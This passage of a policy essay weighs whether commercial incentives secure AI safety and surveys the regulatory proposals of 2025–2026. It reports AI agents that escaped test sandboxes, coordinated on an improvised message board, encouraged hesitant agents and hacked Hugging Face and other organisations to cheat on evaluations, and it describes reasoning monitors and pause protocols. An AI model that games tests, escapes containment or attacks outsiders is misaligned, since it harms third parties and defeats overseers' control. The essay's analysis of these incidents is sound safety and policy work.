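Errors of judgment make this worse. If ten companies honestly estimate the danger of a new system, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to build it, and that estimate is also the most likely to be too low. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overvalued the prize. Trout expects it to affect AI, a young industry with many confident founders.

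The founders might still hold back out of concern for other people. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economics teacher, argues that even staunch supporters of free markets should worry about those markets if they think smarter-than-human AI could cause extinction. It draws on Smith's story of a distant earthquake that kills millions. Smith thought a man would lose more sleep over the coming loss of his little finger than over those deaths, but that his conscience would forbid him to sacrifice the strangers to save the finger. Conscience may well restrain some developers too, but it is harder to rely on when the chance of harm is small, the reward is large, and a competitor seems ready to take the same risk.

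## What safety work do AI companies do without being required to?

The leading AI companies do a good deal of safety work that no law requires. They publish alignment research, pay people to look for dangers in their own models, and have sometimes delayed training. If market incentives are sufficient, companies should keep doing this work when it becomes expensive, and it should protect outsiders as well as customers. As of December 2026, companies have a mixed record of continuing the work when it becomes expensive and a poor record of protecting outsiders.

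### Staff, computing power and money

Headcounts are the best figures available, and they are rough. For a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) tried to count the people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. She compared investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

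*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave the same figure for OpenAI during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. His total included people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse, as well as the alignment team. An independent count of technical safety researchers in 2025, based partly on companies' research agendas, listed only 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, with the caveat that this could be too low. The number of safety staff at OpenAI can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten depending on who is counted.

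The share of staff working on safety also depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. It would need around 350 safety staff by then to keep the same proportion.

Computing power would be a better measure, because experiments on large models are expensive and AI agents now do some of the research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's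 work, that it had never received anything close to 20%. Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of the research.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave a different 20% figure. It said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest research added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered, and that it would not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI hasn't published what share of its computing power the monitored work uses, but if it were 30%, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. Monitoring also catches misbehaviour without necessarily making a model better aligned, so even the company-wide figure wouldn't measure alignment research.

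None of these companies publishes what it spends on alignment. The 3.4% figure can't be used to estimate that spending, because salaries are only part of the cost of developing AI and the total workforce includes salespeople and lawyers. A small alignment team that uses a lot of computing power could cost more than a large policy department.

### Research that companies give away

Published research is the best evidence that companies do more than customers ask of them, since rivals can use it for free.

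A recent Anthropic experiment also suggests that alignment work may become much cheaper. The company asked its model Claude to fix ten kinds of alignment failure in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, and rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception the average was 85%, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. Claude had an advantage in this comparison because it could learn from more than 150 attempts in a single run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals.

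Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 something closer to a real product, an early version of the stronger model Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic estimates it was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. Anthropic released the research software for anyone to use.

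If this holds up, it supports the tech right's argument, because companies will do more safety work without a law requiring it when the work costs very little. But the method needs a test that shows when a model has improved, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a test may not exist for very rare or very new failures. Customers miss these failures for the same reason. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would last through a long period of further reinforcement learning, which seems to cause some bad behavior. A monitor caught the research agents trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs.

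In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control above capability and above finishing a task, THE Journal reported. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, and a business that lets an agent into its accounts would want these properties, so customer demand is a plausible reason for the code. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so until then the draft is evidence of what Microsoft thinks buyers and officials want to hear.

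### When a promise becomes expensive

In 2023 Anthropic made the industry's best-known voluntary commitment, promising to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safety requirements that it thought no developer could meet alone. It promised to publish regular reports on risk.

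The reasoning is respectable, since the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its place. But the promise could only matter when keeping it would hurt Anthropic's business, and competitors were always likely to be part of that situation. Anthropic gave up the commitment for the same reason that race theory predicts companies will give up safety measures that put them at a disadvantage.

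Critics drew harsher conclusions. In a March commentary in Fortune (2026), a protester against Anthropic accused it of spending three years promoting a misleading "race to the top" story while doing the opposite. Yet even this critic asked Anthropic to commit to stopping if others do, and Kaplan's objection doesn't apply to that conditional promise. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Because both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster signed the statement, it probably reflects more than one grievance and is weak evidence about how Anthropic's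 safety work compares with that of its rivals.

OpenAI, which had no such reputation to protect, stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Constantin traces OpenAI's decision to the Hugging Face breach in July and to the internal test results of Astra, then unreleased, on 7 August. Astra did so well that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk, as defined in its own safety framework.

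This is the best evidence that voluntary commitments can still affect what a company does. No law forced OpenAI to hold back important work, but it did so at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". However, two weeks is a short time even in a close race, and the company acted only after its models had attacked somebody.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out, improvised a message board to help one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that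 evaluates AI models, investigated the incident independently. They found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were trying to cheat, and they rarely gave up. A few objected that the attack was unethical and left, while others hesitated until another agent told them to go ahead. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complicated cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had then reinforced it.

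OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and models reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, so they repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw its models escaping in May and let the evaluation run.

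OpenAI already had safeguards that it did not use on these tests. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it already used on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

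OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards, since it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to, but this didn't justify leaving the model unmonitored. OpenAI gave the most protection to the models its customers used, and much less to an experimental model that could harm only outsiders and OpenAI itself. Commercial incentives would produce this pattern, because customers don't see what happens in a test.

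### Other incidents, and who learned of them

The attack prompted other companies to check their own tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test transcripts and found that three of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. These cases were less alarming because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests, had left the internet connected because of a misunderstanding. Anthropic told the organisations, two of which had noticed nothing, and found no evidence of lasting harm. In August Meta reported a similar incident, according to UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?*.

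Google's Gemini had done much the same in May, also in a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords and got into three websites that it treated as within the scope of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google learned of this at the end of July but thought it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September.

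In May, somebody flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Four months later, outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents and said that the company had not told RubyGems. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees only two explanations: either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face investigation, or it found the attack and did not disclose it.

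In the other case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website on 18 June and read unpublished health statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a general address for reporting security problems, according to Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (2026). Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days earlier, apparently without mentioning the breach. On 16 September OpenAI published a new policy that "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain" and described several other incidents, but not this one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach a week later.

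OpenAI apologised, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it admits that it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the agents had not reached anyone's medical records. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

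| Developer and victim | Date | How the developer found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Not clear | Outside researchers named OpenAI in September |
| Google: three companies | May | Learned of it at the end of July | A newspaper report on 18 September |
| OpenAI: Australian health statistics website | 18 June | An internal review in August | The prime minister on 23 September |
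| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | A security alert on 19 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Not given | A review of its tests after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic on 30 July |

Anthropic is the only developer in the table that told the public before a victim, a researcher or a journalist did, and it was following OpenAI's example. OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack a day after it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced that somebody had attacked it. Where the victim had noticed nothing or didn't know whom to blame, OpenAI and Google took weeks or said nothing. A company that keeps quiet in these circumstances avoids angry customers, harm to its reputation and lawsuits, so these incentives have little effect until the facts come out.

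There may be many more cases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites an Axios report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Most may be trivial, and the number that harmed anyone is unknown. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI has started a public record of the harm its models have done to others. It considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case of its kind that it has found.

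### What the companies changed

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If the monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, the people on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company has also written clearer rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. It is training models to stop and report when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI extended its monitoring further in October, after outside testers had found gaps in it.

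By November OpenAI was letting outsiders examine its work more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, will assess its models' alignment and its monitoring from within the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out OpenAI's safeguards for research and internal use, where the summer's failures had shown the company was weakest, as well as those for released products.

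Anthropic suspended every test of hacking ability that might reach the public internet while it reviewed its procedures.

These reforms are substantial, and the tech right can fairly say that companies made them faster than any legislature could have. They also show the limits of relying on accidents to prompt reform. OpenAI added the monitoring after a breach in which the damage was limited to stolen credentials and some private data. It can also weaken the new rules at any time, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

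### Why do companies do it?

Customer demand may not explain all of this work, which would weaken the argument from incentives. The Hugging Face attack did not affect OpenAI's customers, their data or its products, but the company still delayed its research and absorbed the cost of monitoring. It must have had other reasons, or expected customers to care about the next incident. Customer demand does seem to explain why ChatGPT had better safeguards than the research models.

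The beliefs of founders and staff explain much of this voluntary work. In a 2015 email quoted by MacCarthy and Beier, Altman told Musk that if advanced AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines smarter than people. He and a colleague spent that night wondering how to alert everyone else, and he now calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and an alignment lead still at the company agreed that it could.

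People who believe this will do safety work that no customer requests, but the same belief can also justify building the technology faster. As Coxon described it, developers think that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. OpenAI gives a similar reason for automating AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment, although the same systems would also make models more capable.

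Recruitment gives companies a more self-interested motive. Many talented researchers care about safety and can work wherever they like, so a company known for ignoring it would struggle to hire them. In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant argued that interpretability attracts young researchers because it teaches skills they can later use in well-paid engineering jobs, and that companies like to hire them for those skills. Another doubted that managers think this way. If the first is right, companies will favour the kinds of alignment research that train engineers well, which may not be the most important kinds.

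The doubter also made the most direct guess about motives. He estimated that a direct commercial case justifies less than half of the funding for company teams whose stated purpose is to prevent an AI takeover. He based this on personal experience and on what the teams tend to work on, and gave no calculation. His informed impression deserves some weight, and it fits how OpenAI behaved after July. If he is right, a purely commercial company, with no founders or staff who feared catastrophe, would do less than half as much of this work.

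Reputation matters once an incident is public. Within days of OpenAI's admission, executives at other AI companies demanded details, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it about a month later, on the same day that METR and Redwood Research released their joint investigation report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI still left some matters undisclosed. A bad enough accident would also damage companies that had nothing to do with it. Trout treats this as a collective action problem because every developer has an interest in the industry's reputation but bears only part of the damage when it harms that reputation.

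Some of the work isn't really voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models they sell there, including by attacking them, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face attack but did not report the one on RubyGems, perhaps because the law's reporting duty is unclear. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to audits, so political pressure may be part of the reason outside assessors arrived at OpenAI in November. A company that expects regulation can also act early to try to shape it or avoid stricter rules. Because laws and the threat of laws were already in place, the safety work of 2026 doesn't show what the market would supply without them.

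### How much would be enough?

In a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, 70% said that society should give safety research higher priority than it did at the time. The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risk, beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway, so the respondents were asking for more than better products.

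The survey doesn't measure how much more safety work respondents want, since someone who wants 10% more and someone who wants ten times as much would give the same answer. The question was about society as a whole, so governments and universities could do the extra work without companies doing any more. The answers are also three years old, and both the danger and the amount of safety work have grown since. The respondents are machine-learning researchers, who know a lot about models but have no special knowledge of what society should give up to make them safer.

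The guess about commercial funding has a different problem, because it concerns where the money comes from and not whether there is enough of it. A safety team could be far too small or large enough whether it depends on customers' money or its founders' conscience. To judge whether the funding is enough, someone would have to know how much the next million dollars, or the next thousand chips, would reduce the chance of a disaster.

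Companies rarely publish anything that would help answer this question, but OpenAI's account of the July attack comes close for one kind of safety work, protecting outsiders from a company's experiments. OpenAI had a monitoring system that would have caught the attack in time, but did not run it on the tests involved. Afterwards it decided that such monitoring justified using about 20% more computing power. By its own later judgment, then, it had been doing too little to protect outsiders.

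## What rules do advocates of the argument accept?

Most writers who expect incentives to produce alignment accept in practice that somebody has to make companies do more if they do too little to protect outsiders. Dean Ball has backed a California safety law, designed a system of licensed inspectors and called for outside audits. Samuel Hammond wants to stop AI laboratories from withholding safety information from the government. They resist a central agency that writes detailed requirements, or one that companies must ask for permission before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration, which both men had advised or praised, began deciding which models companies could release.

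### Ball's private certifiers

Ball published his most detailed plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, in April 2025. He argues that punishing people who misuse AI is not enough. If somebody used an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. He concludes that any sound system must make developers bear at least some of the cost of the harm they do to others, which implies that market incentives alone are insufficient.

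He doesn't want a single regulator to run it. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and other professions threatened by AI would lobby a powerful agency to protect their jobs. Congress might also starve the agency of money, as Ball thinks it has starved the bureau that enforces chip export controls. His plan therefore divides the work between the government and private certifiers:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses certifiers that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
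2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants to take part chooses a certifier, which checks that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. Victims can no longer sue the certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier finds that it has broken the standards.
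6. The commission regularly audits the certifiers, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

A developer that doesn't take part remains under ordinary law, so the plan forces nobody to do safety work. However, it requires a statute and a public body to oversee the certifiers.

The legal protection gives developers a reason to join, but Ball also thinks it is right in principle. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a telephone. He imagines a world of apes where somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with that intelligence. The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer can often watch for illicit requests and refuse them, and Ball lists such monitoring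 among the safeguards he wants. He also points out that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated, so following that precedent would give AI developers both protection and close oversight.

The plan doesn't protect developers from liability for their own use of a model. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers, and says OpenAI should probably be liable. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Under his plan, a certified OpenAI would still have faced claims over that attack, but it would have been protected from most claims over the $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball imagined in 2026, because that was a case of misuse. He allows for a version in which full protection stops at a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million. That version would work better for catastrophes, because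 the developer would keep whatever incentive the threat of bankruptcy gives it to prevent them.

Much of the plan comes from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their version, a company can choose its regulator and switch to another, but it must have one. Ball kept the competing regulators but made joining optional. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) still recommends regulatory markets, along with a system for registering advanced models.

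### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers that can choose their certifier may choose the least demanding one. Ball's main safeguard is that if a lenient certifier overlooks a problem at one company and a disaster follows, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every company it certified loses its legal protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts careless ones.

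A worked example shows how far this goes. Suppose a lenient certifier saves each customer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost a customer $300 million. Suppose too that each customer has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that ends the certifier's licence. With n customers, each one's expected loss in millions of dollars is

300 × (1 − 0.98^n)

If the lenient certifier has one customer, the loss is $6 million, so choosing it pays. With three customers the loss is about $18 million, still less than the saving. With four it is about $23 million, and the fourth developer would do better with another certifier. The rule stops the whole industry from crowding into one lenient certifier, but in this example it still lets three developers use one, and America has only about half a dozen leading developers.

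The threat to revoke the licence also has to be believable. Revoking it would expose several of the country's most important companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. If developers expect officials to revoke the licence only half the time, six of them can profitably share the lenient certifier.

A certifier could also set low standards and enforce them faithfully. Ball would have the commission judge applicants mainly on technical ability and would not give it broad power to make rules, so it might struggle to show that such a certifier had been negligent. Regular audits of the certifiers would help if the commission were willing to say that a standard was too low.

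Conflicts of interest are a related problem, because many people who can evaluate an advanced model have worked for an AI company and may own shares in one. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The last two measures would make certifiers more independent but probably less expert.

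### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, shares Ball's preference for a market-led system. But in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he doubts that Ball's plan would work when it mattered most. A company that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may not care about lawsuits, because it expects the courts to change along with everything else. It could opt out of certification just before its most dangerous release. Leicht accepts that this situation is unlikely, but he thinks many of the ways AI could go badly wrong would arise in it.

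Government would therefore still need the power and expertise to intervene before a model is released. To recognise a transformative model, it would have to study ordinary commercial ones, duplicating much of the certifiers' work. Leicht expects politicians to neglect this capacity once private certifiers appear to be handling the problem.

His second concern is secrecy. A developer working closely with the government could refuse to show its model to a private certifier because the model is too sensitive, but it could hardly give a government inspector the same excuse. Favoured developers might then escape the standards that bind everyone else. If the government instead required certifiers to meet expensive security standards, few new ones could enter the market, and officials would in effect decide which certifiers existed. Either outcome would weaken the competition Ball relies on.

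Leicht also objects that the plan depends on liability law staying bad. Ball considers tort law something of a lottery, in which judges and juries award very different sums for similar harms. But if legislators fixed this, developers would have less reason to seek certification, so the plan discourages a reform that would benefit everyone else. A moderate fix may be possible, since predictable liability could still be expensive enough to make certification attractive.

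The first objection is the most serious. Requiring a certifier, as in Hadfield and Clark's version, would remove the opt-out that worries Leicht, but it would also make Ball's plan mandatory.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The two California bills show how much compulsion Ball accepts. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 largely lets a developer set its own standard, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided that the standard was too low.

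Ball's main complaint about SB 1047 was that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would have set the first real safety standards through lawsuits. Liability depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and he thinks almost any human action is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Developers of open-weight models would have been especially exposed, because a court could always find that a closed model was easier to control. He also feared that one bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its race with China.

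He gave another reason not to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. Many such thresholds would have missed the reasoning models of late 2024, which were clearly at the frontier, because their gains came from a later stage of training. He would rather regulate companies. He told Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, that a law could identify the relevant companies by their spending on research and development, which they already track carefully because it is tax-deductible. He would base the oversight on bank supervision, in which examiners keep watching a firm's practices and tell it what to fix.

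He came to see the risks as more serious because of those same reasoning models, and he supported SB 53 in 2025. He told Wiblin that transparency and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future, so legislators could adopt them without predicting how the technology would develop. He also said government may be best placed to handle unlikely catastrophes, since markets, insurance and liability may not deal with them efficiently.

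The two positions may be closer than they look. A comment on Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, apparently written by Ball, acknowledges that private contracts don't address catastrophic harm and describes one of his proposals as "not that different from sb 1047".

A reply to Ball and two other critics in Lawfare accepted many of their complaints about SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, but warned that if such laws failed, the likely result was worse laws or none. This was partly wrong. According to Lehane (2026), an OpenAI executive writing for Fox News, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect in 2027. By June, however, the warning about worse laws seemed more plausible.

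### Hammond on what laboratories must tell the government

Hammond reached a similar view out of concern for national security. In his July 2025 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that his main recommendation had long been basic monitoring and oversight of the leading laboratories. He thought extremely powerful autonomous systems might emerge within 18 months, and he did not want the government to be caught off guard. He said the laboratories had so far been good about reporting incidents voluntarily, but he did not want this to depend on their goodwill.

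That amounts to asking for a narrow mandate. In the same post, he approved of steering federal AI money away from states with hostile rules.

Events the following year supported his position. OpenAI and Google each kept quiet for weeks about break-ins by their models while SB 53 was in force. A disclosure law helps only if it covers the incidents that matter and somebody enforces it. A report that goes only to officials doesn't help victims who don't know they were attacked.

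### How security fears led to compulsion

At the start of June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models and giving the government access to them up to 30 days before release. He had pulled the order at the last minute a week earlier, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. His chief of staff, his Treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it despite David Sacks's efforts to block it. The immediate concern was cybersecurity, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find and exploit software weaknesses.

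Ball called the order a mistake. He said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and he thought it was egregious that the administration was classifying the details. Dave Kasten, another policy analyst, thought the 30 days were a reasonable compromise but asked about models that companies use internally. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew it existed.

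The government soon backed the voluntary system with compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of American companies.

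In *What Should Be Done*, a Foundation for American Innovation post dated 26 June 2026, Ball argued that all this amounted to "de facto involuntary licensing". The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a company in effect needs a licence if the government can keep its product off the market until officials are satisfied. Ball's chief complaint was that nobody knew how to satisfy them. He thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

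Ball wanted developers to publish safety frameworks and independent auditors to check them, consistent with his call in May for mandatory audits. In June he was therefore objecting to secret discretion, and he was willing to replace it with rules that companies could read in advance.

Delay is expensive because, as Ball explains in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model earns most of its money over four months, a 19-day withdrawal during that period costs the developer about a sixth of that money. Ball adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that the government might approve.

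A penalty this large could be a powerful incentive for alignment, because a developer that expected officials to block unsafe models would do the safety work before it applied. But it can do this only if it knows what work officials will accept. If officials keep the standard secret, or have none, a developer may get better results by hiring lobbyists.

Leicht's *Locked Down* explains why security officials take control anyway. They ask whether somebody could jailbreak or steal a model, and companies answer that it would take time or probably wouldn't happen often, which doesn't satisfy an intelligence official. In 2026 national security concerns did make the government want AI it could control, as the argument from incentives predicts, but the government found it quicker to order companies to hold back their models than to pay for research that would make the models safe.

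The administration has not settled on one approach. In September it returned to voluntary promises with the White House accord. An IAPP report calls the accord a continuation of self-regulation, and the report's headline describes its commitments as "morally binding". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). The June system also remained in place, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

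### Who wants binding rules?

Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department acted against his company, Anthropic. He says the company had supported transparency laws while the risks were still hard to define, because rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which stops unsafe aircraft from flying.

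Amodei's proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. Amodei wants the government's power limited to the four risks, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A day later, Anthropic lost access to its own market under a system that had no such published limits.

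He would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The second option is very close to Ball's plan. The two men agree on who could do the testing, but disagree about whether a developer may decline it and whether the government may stop a release.

Sacks mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The comparison with aviation has a weakness, though, because engineers can test whether a wing will hold, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will behave safely when it detects no monitoring. A licence based on poor tests could give a dangerous model official approval.

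OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Amodei's essay, takes a middle position. It would require developers to let CAISI evaluate the most capable models, but CAISI could not approve or block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI specified preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, much more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would need. A company could gain relief from state law years before federal assessors were ready to inspect it.

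The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposes the same bargain. CAISI would license independent auditors, and leading developers would have to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own framework. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Transformer considered the draft the best AI safety bill yet but doubted that it would pass. The draft did not require companies to follow an auditor's advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. Several safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the draft.

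In *The Myth of Inevitability*, a November article for Just Security, the law professor David Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted by the Center for the Study of Federalism, he answers the worry about capture by calling America's decentralised system "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Ball shares this worry and also wants several regulators instead of one. But his plan lets developers choose their certifier, whereas any developer doing business in California has to follow that state's law. Fifty different state laws would be a burden, which is why Ball would prefer a federal version of his scheme.

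### Matching the rule to the failure

The available rules correct different failures, although much of the debate over mandates treats them as one thing. Some writers would begin with rewards. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits for safety research, an advantage in government purchasing for systems that pass safety checks, and public recognition for careful developers. It cites Volvo, which built its brand on safety. But American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, so buyers of other makes did not have to wait for the market to reward carmakers for installing them.

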